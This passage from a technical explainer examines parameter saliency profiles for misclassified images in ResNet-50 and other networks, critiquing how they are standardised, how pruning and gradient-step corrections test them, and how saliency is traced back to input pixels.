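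The theorems also don't cover masking, because it reduces a weight by 100% ($\epsilon_i = -1$) and the second theorem assumes small changes. The gradient-times-parameter score therefore measures sensitivity, which we can extrapolate to estimate contribution. The extrapolation is exact for $w_1$ in the example, where the output falls linearly, but it is off by a factor of two when the gate covers both of neuron 1's weights, because the output then follows a curve. Averaging the slope at several values of $g$ between 0 and 1 would account for that curve.

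## Computing a saliency profile for a misclassified image

Levin and colleagues' method uses the absolute gradient of the loss to rank a network's filters for each photograph. They applied it mainly to those that the network had misclassified. For ResNet-50, the 50-layer image classifier they used most, one backward pass gives about 25 million derivatives, and averaging reduces these to roughly 25,000 filter scores.

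### From one photograph to a ranked list

The method needs an image $x$, its true label $y$, and a validation set $D$ of labelled images that the network didn't see in training. It first computes the absolute value of the loss gradient on $x$ with respect to each weight, then averages these values within each filter $k$ to get the filter's raw score $\bar s(x,y)_k$.

Doing this for every image in $D$ gives each filter a mean score $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The final score compares the filter's score on this image with its usual scores:

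$$\hat s(x,y)_k = \frac{\bar s(x,y)_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

A standardised score of 2 means that the filter's score on this image is two standard deviations above that filter's mean. The list of standardised scores for all the filters is the image's saliency profile. In pseudocode:

```
# once per network
for each labelled image (x, y) in D:
    g = gradient of the loss on (x, y) for all weights
    for each filter k:
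        S[x, k] = mean of |g[i]| over the weights i in k
for each filter k:
    mu[k]    = mean of S[x, k] over D
    sigma[k] = standard deviation of S[x, k] over D

# for the misclassified image x*
for each filter k:
    score[k] = (S[x*, k] - mu[k]) / sigma[k]
sort the filters by score, highest first
```

The images have to come from outside the training set because, as Levin and colleagues explain, a network trained to convergence has gradients near zero on its training data. Convergence only makes the average gradient zero, and individual images could still have large gradients that cancel. But a network that fits its training images closely has a small gradient on each of them, so a profile of a training image would show little. Computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training images would also make both too small, and almost any new photograph would look abnormal.

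Levin and colleagues report that computing a saliency profile takes seconds per image on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over the 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would take about 14 hours at one second per image. The usual shortcut of computing one gradient for a whole batch doesn't work here, because positive and negative derivatives from different images would cancel before we could take their absolute values. However, we only have to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ once per network.

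Only the averaging step uses convolutional filters, so we can apply the method to other networks by grouping the weights differently. Levin and colleagues average over the columns of the weight matrices in BERT, an early transformer language model. Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, apply the method to a transformer for images by averaging over the attention weights that compute queries, keys and values.

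### What standardising changes

Before standardisation, ResNet-50's shallow filters, those closest to the image, score higher than its deep filters. Levin and colleagues give three possible reasons. Early filters detect edges and textures, which appear in almost every image. Shallow layers usually have fewer filters, so each has more influence. And an early filter's effect accumulates through the later layers.

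Weight sharing probably also contributes. ResNet-50 applies each first-layer filter at 12,544 positions in a standard-sized image, but most filters in its last group of layers at only 49. The derivative for a first-layer weight is therefore a sum of 256 times as many terms, although some will cancel.

Here is an invented example with three filters:

| Filter | Score on this image | Mean over $D$ | Standard deviation | Standardised score |
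|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shallow) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| B (middle) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.5 |
| C (deep) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 5 |

The raw scores rank the filters A, B, C, and the standardised scores rank them C, A, B. Filter C has by far the smallest gradient, but that gradient is three times its usual size. Filter A's gradient is eleven times larger than C's but is close to normal for A.

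The 2021 version of the paper used the absolute value of the difference, $|\bar s-\mu|/\sigma$. Filter B would score 0.5 under this formula, and a filter with an unusually small gradient could rank near the top. The 2022 version drops the absolute value, which makes more sense if the aim is to find filters that need correcting.

Levin and colleagues deliberately use standardisation to discard filters that matter for every image, because they want to find filters that cause errors on particular images. They argue that adjusting a single early filter could improve the result on any given image but would destroy performance on others. This is plausible for a converged network, where the signed derivatives for each weight average about zero over the training images. If those derivatives are also large, reducing the loss on some images requires changing the weight in the opposite direction from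 others.

On new images, however, the derivatives may not average out. Suppose all the new photographs have a yellow tint, and one filter needs the same correction on each of them. Its gradient would be large every time, so its mean $\mu_k$ over those photographs would also be large, and its standardised scores would not stand out. Absolute values make this harder to notice, because they don't show whether the corrections for different images go in the same direction or in opposite ones.

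### When the same score means different things

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all the filters on one scale, but two filters with the same standardised score may not be equally abnormal. Wang and Sato interpret abnormality as rarity, so a score is more abnormal if the filter is less likely to exceed it on a randomly chosen image. They prove that ranking filters by standardised score gives the same order as ranking them by rarity if every filter's scores are normally distributed. Real scores may not be, because they can't be negative and a few images may produce very large ones.

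An artificial case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a filter scores 1 on a fraction $p$ of images and 0 on the rest. Its mean is $p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so whenever it scores 1, its standardised score is

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

This standardised value is 1 for a filter that responds to half of all images and 9.9 for one that responds to one image in a hundred. A normal variable would almost never be 9.9 standard deviations above its mean, but the second filter reaches that value on 1% of images. Standardisation therefore favours filters that are usually inactive and occasionally respond strongly.

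Wang and Sato propose an alternative based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the risk of events such as once-in-a-century floods. For each filter, they choose a threshold $T_k$ that the filter's score exceeds on 10% of validation images. They then fit a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those scores exceed the threshold. The probability of a score more than $x$ above the threshold is approximately

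$$P(\bar S_k > T_k + x) \approx 0.1\left(1+\frac{\beta_k x}{\alpha_k}\right)^{-1/\beta_k},$$

where $\alpha_k$ now stands for the scale of the curve and $\beta_k$ for its shape. The filter with the smallest probability ranks first. This avoids assuming that the scores are normal, since curves of this family approximate the upper tails of many different distributions.

To compare the two rankings, Wang and Sato counted how often filters from each group of layers in ResNet-50 appeared among the top 25 for an ImageNet image. The table shows these shares next to each group's share of the network's filters, calculated from their filter counts. The groups run from the shallowest, conv1, to the deepest, conv5_x.

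| Group of layers | Share of all filters | Share of top 25, standardised score | Share of top 25, extreme-value score |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 7.2% |
| conv2_x | 5.1% | 0.6% | 24.8% |
| conv3_x | 13.5% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| conv4_x | 40.6% | 24.2% | 15.1% |
| conv5_x | 40.6% | 73.6% | 50.8% |

Standardisation thus replaces a tilt towards shallow filters with a tilt towards deep ones. Wang and Sato suspect that dividing by $\sigma_k$ causes this, since the mean and the standard deviation both fall from conv1 to conv5_x. That can't be the whole explanation, because if a layer's gradients were ten times smaller on every image, the difference $\bar s_k-\mu_k$ would also be ten times smaller and the standardised score would stay the same. The shape of the distributions probably matters too. If deep filters respond to more specific content, they will more often behave like the filter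 that is active on one image in a hundred.

The extreme-value ranking covers more of the network, but it is also unbalanced. The 64 filters of conv1 take 7.2% of the places, about 25 times their share of the network. We don't know how the filters responsible for ImageNet errors are distributed over the layers, so the table doesn't show which ranking is better.

### Profiles of correct and incorrect classifications

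Levin and colleagues found that misclassified images have higher standardised scores on average than correctly classified ones. In ResNet-50, the deeper layers are the most salient for misclassified images, while earlier layers are often the most salient for correctly classified images.

With the 2022 formula, these two observations about depth are equivalent, because each filter's standardised scores average exactly zero over the whole validation set. A filter that averages above zero on the misclassified images must therefore average below zero on the others. ResNet-50 misclassifies over 10,000 of the 50,000 images, so a filter that averages 1 on those must average roughly −0.3 on the rest. The filters with the highest averages on misclassified images are thus the ones with the lowest averages on correctly classified images.

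Levin and colleagues also plotted average profiles for three other networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-19, an older and simpler design with 5,504 filters; Inception v3, which runs filters of different sizes side by side; and DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block. They treat ResNet-50 as an example of the general behaviour. But they compare the networks only in plots and don't measure how much the profiles of correctly and incorrectly classified images differ in each one, so it's hard to say whether the effect is stronger in some designs than in others.

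In their view, the higher scores on misclassified images support the idea that salient filters are malfunctioning, because a correct classification should involve few or no malfunctioning filters. But another explanation doesn't require any filter to malfunction.

### The error vector

An image classifier's last layer produces a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

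$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y.$$

To see how the loss depends on logit $z_k$, differentiate each term. The first gives $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. The second gives −1 if $k$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. Writing $y_k$ for a label that is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, we get

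$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k.$$

*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) includes the same derivation. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), a study of which training images matter most, calls the list of these differences the error vector.

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. If a network gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, its error vector is (−0.1, 0.08, 0.02). If it misclassifies the image as the second class, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05, the error vector is (−0.8, 0.75, 0.05). The norms (lengths) of these vectors are about 0.13 and 1.10, so the second is more than eight times as long.

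Backpropagation starts from the error vector. In the last layer, the derivative for the weight that connects activation $u_j$ to logit $z_k$ is $(p_k-y_k)u_j$, as *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) shows in matrix form. To go further back, the algorithm multiplies the error vector by the output weights, a step that *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) writes out, and then continues through the earlier layers. For any weight in the network, the chain rule gives

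$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i} = \sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

The derivatives of the logits differ from weight to weight, but the error vector is the same for every weight. Making the error vector ten times longer without changing its direction would make every derivative of the loss ten times larger, and so would increase every filter's average tenfold.

On a misclassified image, the error vector is always fairly long. Some other class has a higher probability than the true one, so the true class has a probability below one half and its entry in the error vector is below −0.5. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) uses the similar fact that the error vector can't be zero while the example is misclassified in a proof about training. On an image that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence, no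 entry is larger than 0.01 in size.

Standardisation doesn't remove this difference, because it compares each image with a validation set in which most images are correctly classified. Consider an extreme case in which each filter's score is the norm of the error vector multiplied by a constant for that filter. Let the norm be 0.1 on 80% of images, which the network gets right, and 1.1 on the 20% it gets wrong. Its mean is then 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.4. The filter's constant cancels, so on every misclassified image every filter has a standardised score of

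$$\frac{1.1-0.3}{0.4} = 2,$$

and on every correctly classified image it has a score of −0.5. The misclassified images have higher scores throughout the network, even though the filters do nothing different on them.

In real networks, the derivatives of the logits vary with the image. The entries of the error vector always add up to zero, so a weight that raises all the logits equally has a loss derivative of zero, however wrong the answer is. The weights with large loss derivatives change the logits relative to one another, especially the true class's logit relative to those of the classes the network wrongly favours. A longer error vector therefore tends to raise the saliency scores, but not necessarily every one.

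*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* provides some evidence that the tendency is strong. It reports that in the first few epochs (passes through the training set), the norm of an image's error vector is a good approximation to the norm of its whole gradient. A replication, *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), confirms the results overall but not those for gradients taken before training begins, when it finds that the norm of an image's gradient correlates with the norm of the image itself. Neither study is direct evidence about the fully trained networks that Levin and colleagues used.

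Another of their results fits the explanation. They recomputed the profiles with the network's predicted label in place of the true one, which makes it possible to use unlabelled images. Misclassified images still had higher average scores than correctly classified ones, but lower scores than the same images had with their true labels. The error vector would produce both effects. For any class $c$ used as the label, its squared norm is

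$$\sum_k p_k^2 - 2p_c + 1,$$

which gets smaller as $p_c$ grows. The predicted class has the highest probability, so using it as the label always gives a shorter error vector than using the true class of a misclassified image. And networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, which leaves misclassified images with longer error vectors than correctly classified ones even under the predicted label.

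A high standardised score on a misclassified image is therefore weak evidence that a filter malfunctioned, since many filters would score highly simply because the answer was wrong. This is an inference from the formulas, not a finding of Levin and colleagues. Comparing each misclassified image only with images whose error vectors have a similar norm could test it. This would take little extra computation, because the norm depends only on the predicted probabilities and needs no extra passes through the network, as *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) notes for its use during training.

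The ranking of filters within one image is more informative than the size of their scores, because a filter that stands out from the others on the same image must differ from them, though the difference may be harmless. For example, if one filter's score normally follows the length of the error vector closely and another's also varies for unrelated reasons, the first will tend to rank higher on misclassified images. To find out whether a top-ranked filter is responsible for the error, we have to change it and see how the prediction changes, as Levin and colleagues did.

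### Noise, small attacks and a sparsity penalty

Levin and colleagues tried several other ways to calculate the profile, including SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to copies of an image and averages the resulting gradients. They report that the profiles were consistent with the original method's. For a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 had labelled "killer whale", the two methods gave very similar results with up to 10% noise. With 50% noise, the network gave the altered photograph other wrong labels, such as "mongoose" and "plane", and the method's maps of the pixels behind the high scores no longer agreed. This makes sense, because a profile describes a particular error and the network was now making different ones.

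Another variant measures how the weights would move in a small attack. Starting from the trained weights $\theta_0$, it looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that raise or lower the loss on one image the most while staying within a distance $\epsilon$ of the start:

$$\|\theta-\theta_0\| < \epsilon.$$

The score of each weight is then the distance it moved, $|\theta^*_i-\theta_{0,i}|$. Levin and colleagues tested this on 100 random images from the ImageNet validation set, with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$. They compared the resulting profiles with the original ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The average similarity was 0.99, and on average 95% of the original profile's 100 most salient filters were also in the attack's top 100. The two methods' profiles gradually diverged as $\epsilon$ increased.

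The close agreement is expected for such a small change. A total distance of $10^{-4}$ spread over 25 million weights is about $2\times10^{-8}$ per weight, and at that scale the loss is almost exactly linear. The best move under a linear loss is a step of length $\epsilon$ along or against the gradient, so the size of each weight's change is proportional to its absolute gradient. The result is therefore a check that the two calculations match, not further evidence that the top filters caused the error. Levin and colleagues note that the attack is more flexible because one can choose the limit and the optimiser, but it may take more computing.

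They also tried an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\sum_i|\theta_i-\theta_{0,i}|$ to the loss to concentrate the change in fewer weights. They added the penalty both to the attack and to the loss in their original gradient calculation. The profiles from these two penalised versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Every term of the penalty has a sharp corner at $\theta_0$, so its derivative is undefined there and the gradient depends on the convention used.

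Standardising the attack's profiles could produce different results from standardising the originals, even though the profiles look almost the same. An attack that uses its full allowance moves the weights by a total distance of $\epsilon$, whatever the size of the gradient. Its scores therefore don't grow with the length of the error vector, and a misclassified image would no longer score higher just because its whole gradient was larger. Cosine similarity doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores the overall size of the profiles.

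## Testing whether salient filters cause the errors

Levin and colleagues tested their ranking by changing the highest-scoring filters and recording how the network's predictions changed. They also checked whether images with similar saliency profiles were misclassified in similar ways. Most tests used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, so the results come mainly from image classifiers that were standard in 2021 and 2022.

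### Pruning the salient filters

For each misclassified image in the validation set, Levin and colleagues pruned up to 100 filters from the top of the ranking. They pruned a filter by setting its weights to zero, along with the shift $\beta$ in the batch normalisation that follows it. For comparison, they pruned the same number of filters chosen at random, and the same number from the bottom of the ranking. The table gives averages over all the misclassified images.

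| Measure | Most salient filters | Random filters | Least salient filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the wrong class | Falls by up to 30% with 100 filters | Falls by about 7% | No effect |
| Confidence in the true class | Peaks at about 20 filters, then falls | Rises much more slowly | No significant effect |
| Images corrected | Peaks at 12% with about 30 filters, then falls | Rises more slowly, never higher than for the most salient | Some, but fewer than for random filters |

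Wang and Sato independently repeated this experiment on ResNet-50, with similar results. They found that pruning the top 50 filters reduced confidence in the wrong class by 25%, and that their extreme-value ranking corrected up to 12% of the images. The two rankings did this almost equally well, even though they favour different layers.

The salient filters have more influence on these predictions than random ones, but removing them leaves 88% of the errors uncorrected even at the best setting. That figure is for pruning the same number of filters on every image. Some images may need five removed and others fifty, so pruning could probably correct more errors if the number varied. The true class also gains very little confidence, as the axis for its average gain in the published plot ends at 1.5%. Since class probabilities add up to 1, most of the confidence that the wrong class loses must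 go to other wrong classes.

Wang and Sato suggest that pruning random filters corrects some errors because the selection may include salient filters. This can't explain much, because 50 filters drawn from about 25,000 will include any of the top 50 only about one time in ten. They also suggest that zeroed filters contribute equally to every class and so even out the probabilities, which seems more plausible. Another reason is that the network misclassifies every image in the test before pruning, so changing a prediction can't lower the score. If two classes are almost tied, a tiny disturbance can swap them. This would also explain how pruning the least salient filters corrected some images while hardly changing the average confidence.

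Pruning may not turn off a ResNet-50 filter completely, although Levin and colleagues intended it to. Batch normalisation usually subtracts a stored average from each channel, so a zeroed filter can still pass on a constant. About two thirds of the filters are at the end of a block, where the network adds their output to a copy of the block's input, so the next layer still receives that copy. Pruning still removes what the filter detected in the image, so the comparison with random filters is fair.

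### What happens to correct predictions

Levin and colleagues also pruned the salient filters of images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and the network's confidence in the correct answer fell. Pruning salient filters therefore makes the network less confident in its answer, whether right or wrong.

This is a problem for the claim that salient filters are malfunctioning. The predicted class has the highest score, and disrupting filters that strongly affect the scores will usually lower it. On a misclassified image, that drop looks like a partial repair. The small rise in true-class confidence doesn't show that the filters caused the error, because the true class is often among the next most probable classes and would gain from almost any drop in the top one. A better test would compare its gain with that of other classes that started with similar probabilities. If pruning removed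 the cause of the error, the true class should gain more than they do.

Random filters are also a weak control because they differ from the salient ones in depth. The standardised ranking favours deep filters, so part of the 30% drop might come from pruning filters in late layers. Drawing the random filters from the same layers as the salient ones would remove this difference.

In another version of the test, Levin and colleagues added small Gaussian noise to the salient filters instead of zeroing them, and found similar trends. However, the noise test is close to measuring the score again. If each weight in a set $S$ receives independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the change in loss has, to first order, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

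$$\tau\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S} g_i^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to weight $i$. Weights with larger derivatives produce larger changes in both directions, and larger changes flip more predictions.

Pruning is a more independent test because, to first order, its effect depends on the gradient-times-parameter scores, which can be small even when the gradients are large. The results are therefore good evidence that the ranking finds influential filters, but they don't show how accurately it measures each filter's influence. Testing that would require predicting the effects of ablations that weren't used to fit or choose the method.

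### Images with similar profiles

If a profile describes a particular kind of mistake, images with similar profiles should share that mistake. Levin and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine between two standardised profiles and found each image's nearest neighbours in the ImageNet validation set. The neighbours of a misclassified image were mostly other misclassified images involving the same two classes, sometimes with the classes reversed. For example, the network labelled one Great Pyrenees a kuvasz (another large white dog), and that image's four nearest neighbours were all confusions between the two breeds.

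Another group consisted of beagles and basset hounds mistaken for each other. Levin and colleagues noticed that the photographs were taken from a high angle or left out the dogs' legs, which are a major difference between the breeds. This is a reasonable explanation, but they arrived at it by looking at the matches. They don't report how often correctly classified photographs of the same breeds also hide the legs.

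Neighbours found using only VGG-19's shallow filters shared basic properties such as colour distribution, while those found using only its deep filters had more abstract similarities. This fits the usual view of what shallow and deep layers detect.

The reversed pairs are harder to interpret, because correcting the two errors requires opposite changes. One image needs more "Great Pyrenees" and less "kuvasz", and the other needs the reverse. Their profiles can still match because the score uses absolute values. Suppose there are three classes and the error vectors (predicted probabilities minus the correct label) are

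$$e_1 = (-0.8,\;0.75,\;0.05), \qquad e_2 = (0.75,\;-0.8,\;0.05).$$

The cosine between them is −0.99, so they point in almost opposite directions. The cosine between their elementwise absolute values is 0.998. If the logits respond to the weights in the same way on both images, the loss gradients are also nearly opposite, but the saliency profiles are nearly identical. Similar profiles therefore suggest that two images involve the same decision, but they don't show that the same correction would help both.

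Levin and colleagues also measured how often an image's nearest neighbours were classified correctly, using 10,000 correctly classified and 10,000 misclassified images. On average, 89.0% of the ten nearest neighbours of a correctly classified image were also correctly classified, compared with 10.8% for a misclassified image. Random neighbours would give about 50%, because the two groups are the same size.

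The length of the error vector could produce this separation without any filter malfunctioning. In the extreme case from the previous section, all filters shared one positive score on misclassified images and one negative score on correctly classified ones. The cosine between two images' profiles would then be 1 if the images were of the same kind and −1 if they were not, so all of an image's neighbours would be of its own kind. Real profiles are less uniform, but the same effect will tend to separate the two kinds of image.

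For comparison, Levin and colleagues searched for neighbours using the network's late-layer activations. These neighbours looked more alike in structure but didn't share the same mistakes, and most were correctly classified. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a saliency profile is calculated from the true label and the activations are not. We can already tell which classes the network confused from the label and the predicted probabilities. A stricter control would search for neighbours using the absolute error vectors alone. If it found the same pairs of dogs, the filter scores would have added little to what we could learn from the network's output.

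The evidence from language models is anecdotal. Levin and colleagues gave BERT short factual sentences with one word hidden and listed the five nearest neighbours of four sentences that it had completed wrongly. In one, BERT located D'Olier Street in "Paris" instead of "Dublin". The two nearest sentences were about where Huguenots lived or settled, and BERT had wrongly completed both with "France". BERT completed a sentence about architects with "actors", and its wrong answers for the three nearest neighbours were also "actor" or "actors". But in an example about Martin Luther, the wrong answers were only weakly related. Levin and colleagues call these results preliminary. The neighbouring sentences also have similar subjects and wording, so an ordinary measure of sentence similarity might find many of them.

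### Correcting an image with one gradient step

The other main test changes the salient filters in the direction that lowers the loss. Levin and colleagues took one gradient descent step separately for each of more than 10,000 misclassified validation images, changing only the chosen filters. They tried between 1 and 300 filters, at most about 1.2% of ResNet-50. The step size was 0.001, the learning rate at the end of the network's original training.

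Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many images as updating the whole network. Wang and Sato found that one gradient step on 25 filters corrected about half of the misclassified images. These percentages are much higher than the 12% for pruning, which makes sense because a gradient step uses the sign of every derivative and the true label, while pruning only sets weights to zero.

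However, filters chosen for their large gradients should do better than random filters in this comparison almost by construction. Let $g_S$ be the list of loss derivatives for the weights in the salient filters, and $g_R$ the same list for the random filters. To first order, a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by $\eta\|g_S\|^2$ for the salient filters and $\eta\|g_R\|^2$ for the random ones.

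Levin and colleagues recognised this problem and rescaled the gradients of the random and least salient filters to the same length as those of the salient ones. This made all the steps equally long, but some of the advantage remained. The rescaled step on the random filters lowers the loss by about

$$\eta\,\|g_S\|\,\|g_R\|.$$

If the random filters' gradient is a fifth as long as the salient filters', a plain step on the random filters lowers the loss 1/25 as much. A rescaled step lowers it 1/5 as much, because steps of equal length still lower the loss more where the gradient is larger. The salient filters aren't guaranteed this advantage, since the ranking uses standardised scores and a high-ranking filter can have a small gradient in absolute terms. But we'd expect changing the salient filters to lower the loss more even if none of them had malfunctioned.

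Wang and Sato also tried a simpler method, in which they selected filters with large gradients from only the last group of layers and updated them for one step. This did 5 to 10% better on every measure than either Levin and colleagues' ranking or Wang and Sato's own. They suspect that a network trained on a dataset as varied as ImageNet already detects useful features, so adjusting its late filters is enough to change the answer. If so, a successful correction doesn't show that the filter ranking found the source of the error.

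They therefore looked for a case in which the early layers needed correcting. They trained a ResNet-18 on handwritten digits from MNIST, which have plain black backgrounds, and tested it on SVHN, which contains colour photographs of house numbers. Updating only the last group of layers now did almost nothing. Updating the filters chosen by Levin and colleagues' ranking lowered confidence in the wrong class by only 2%, compared with up to 6% for the extreme-value ranking. The smaller drop may be because 96% of the filters in Levin and colleagues' top 20 were still in the last group. Wang and Sato report a similar result for shifts between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The extreme-value ranking does better in these cases, but a 6% drop in wrong-class confidence is still small.

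A result from language models gives another reason not to infer where a fault lies from a successful edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 factual statements that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which involves corrupting the subject's name in the prompt, then restoring the model's original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers bring back the right answer. They then edited the weights in various layers to replace the fact with a false claim. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

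Hase and colleagues point out that editing a suggested location doesn't show whether editing elsewhere would work as well. Levin and colleagues went further than many such studies by also testing random and least salient filters. But Wang and Sato's selection from the least salient filters shows that the top filters in Levin and colleagues' ranking weren't the best ones to edit.

### Whether the correction carries over to other images

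Levin and colleagues call correcting the image itself a sanity check and give more weight to the update's effect on similar images. After each single-image update, they tested the network on that image's ten nearest neighbours among the images it had misclassified in ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set. Updating the salient filters corrected more neighbours and raised the network's confidence in their true classes more than updating random or least salient filters did. The scale for the average share corrected runs only to about 30%, so most neighbours remained misclassified.

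This is stronger evidence than correcting the original image, because the update didn't use the neighbours' labels. When a step on image $a$ changes the filters in $S$, the loss on image $b$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\sum_{i\in S} g_{a,i}\,g_{b,i}.$$

When two images have similar profiles, their derivatives are large in the same filters, so the individual terms tend to be large in magnitude. The terms can still be negative, because the profiles don't include the derivatives' signs. The improvement among neighbours therefore shows that the signed gradients agree often enough for the same step to help.

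For reversed pairs, though, the signs should mostly disagree. An update that makes the network more likely to call one dog a Great Pyrenees should make it harder to correct a kuvasz already mistaken for a Great Pyrenees. Levin and colleagues conclude that neighbours "can be corrected altogether" by updating the filters on a single image, but such an update is unlikely to correct neighbours with the opposite confusion. Reporting the two kinds of neighbour separately would test this, whereas averaging them could hide both a large improvement and some harm.

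The improvement could also have a simpler explanation. One step might make the network more likely to answer "Great Pyrenees" in general. That would correct other Great Pyrenees that the network had called kuvasz, whether or not the original errors had the same cause. It might also make the network misclassify some kuvasz that it had classified correctly. The neighbour test can't detect these new errors because it includes only images that were already misclassified.

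Levin and colleagues acknowledge that the updates introduced new errors, but they don't report how many. They leave overall accuracy to future work and say they aren't proposing a new fine-tuning method. However, the number of new errors would also help show whether the filters were malfunctioning. Repairing a malfunctioning filter should improve some predictions without damaging many others, while a general shift towards one class would replace one kind of error with another.

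Levin and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning experiment on VGG-19, again counting corrected images and neighbours. They used a step ten times smaller because VGG-19's training had ended at a lower learning rate. VGG-19 has far fewer filters, so 300 of them make up 5.5% of the network. The repeat helps to show that the effect isn't specific to ResNet-50. However, it used the same kind of selection and update, so it gives filters with large gradients the same built-in advantage.

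### Tests on memorised labels

No one knows which parts of a network cause an ordinary ImageNet error, so researchers cannot check a filter ranking against the true answer. They can avoid this problem by using mislabelled training data. If a network learns to call a particular photograph of a cat "truck", it must have memorised that label, and they can look for the parts that store it.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after giving 10% of the images wrong labels. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they used gradients to find the most important channel (the output of one filter), set it to zero, and repeated this until the prediction changed. They had to zero an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled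 one. The channels were spread over several layers.

Their search avoids two weaknesses of the pruning test. It recalculates the gradients after each removal, so it can account for interactions between channels. It also looks for channels whose removal would raise the loss on the chosen image while lowering the average loss on a random batch, which makes it less likely to damage the network's overall performance. Accuracy on the remaining training images was 10% higher after the search targeted a mislabelled image than after it targeted a correctly labelled one, so removing memorised labels did less damage.

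These results support the idea that a handful of filters can determine a network's answer to one image, and that gradients can help find them. But Maini and colleagues were breaking answers that the network had learned, while Levin and colleagues were trying to repair answers to new photographs. Breaking an answer is usually easier than repairing it, because changing it to any other class is enough. A memorised label also has a definite origin in training, whereas an error on a new photograph may occur because no filter ever learned the distinction it needed, in which case there may be no faulty filter to find.

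*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) controlled where memorisation could happen in four 12-layer language models, including BERT. Training on one task updated every layer, but training on a second task, with 15% of its labels changed, updated only two neighbouring layers. The researchers then calculated the gradient for forgetting the wrong labels and summed its absolute values in each layer. The layer with the largest sum was one of the two correct layers just over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

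Large gradients were a useful clue, but they identified the wrong layer in more than a third of cases. For Pythia, one of the models, they were barely better than guessing. Dankers and Titov tried normalising the gradients by those of correctly labelled examples, which resembles Levin and colleagues' standardisation, but this didn't make the method reliable. Swapping layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels was far more accurate, though they caution that this approach suits an experiment in which whole layers were frozen. Their scores covered whole layers and many examples at once, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often a filter ranking is right for one photograph.

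## Tracing salient filters back to parts of the image

Even an accurate ranking of filters is hard to interpret, because few people could say what the top filter responds to. Levin and colleagues therefore added a method that highlights the pixels that affect the saliency of a chosen set of filters. Their main example is the great white shark that ResNet-50 labelled "killer whale".

### A map for ten filters

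The method starts from the image's standardised saliency profile $\hat s$ and a set $F$ of filters to investigate. In all their experiments with these maps, Levin and colleagues chose the ten most salient filters. They multiply those ten entries by 100 and leave the others alone, which gives a boosted profile $t$. They then measure the cosine distance between the two profiles,

$$D = 1-\frac{\hat s\cdot t}{\|\hat s\|\,\|t\|},$$

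and take its gradient with respect to the image:

$$M_F = \left|\nabla_x D\right|.$$

The network's weights stay fixed, and the boosted profile is only a target. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would quickly move the real profile towards or away from that target.

The factor of 100 turns out not to matter. Let $A$ be the sum of the squared scores in $F$ and $B$ the same sum for all the other filters. If we hold $t$ fixed, the derivative of $D$ with respect to a filter's score $\hat s_i$ is proportional to $-B\hat s_i$ for the chosen filters and to $A\hat s_i$ for the rest. By the chain rule and the quotient rule, the map is then proportional to

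$$\left|\nabla_x\frac{A}{B}\right|.$$

A factor of 2 or 1,000 would change the map's overall brightness but not which pixels it highlights. A bright pixel therefore strongly affects how far the ten filters stand out from the rest of the profile, either by changing their scores or by changing the roughly 25,000 others.

### Why this takes a derivative of a derivative

Each score in the profile is already built from derivatives of the loss with respect to weights. Asking how a pixel affects the score means differentiating again, this time with respect to the pixel. For pixel $p$ and filter $k$,

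$$\frac{\partial\hat s_k}{\partial x_p} = \frac{1}{\sigma_k|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i\in\alpha_k}\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_p\,\partial\theta_i},$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to weight $i$. The filter's mean $\mu_k$ disappears because it doesn't depend on this image.

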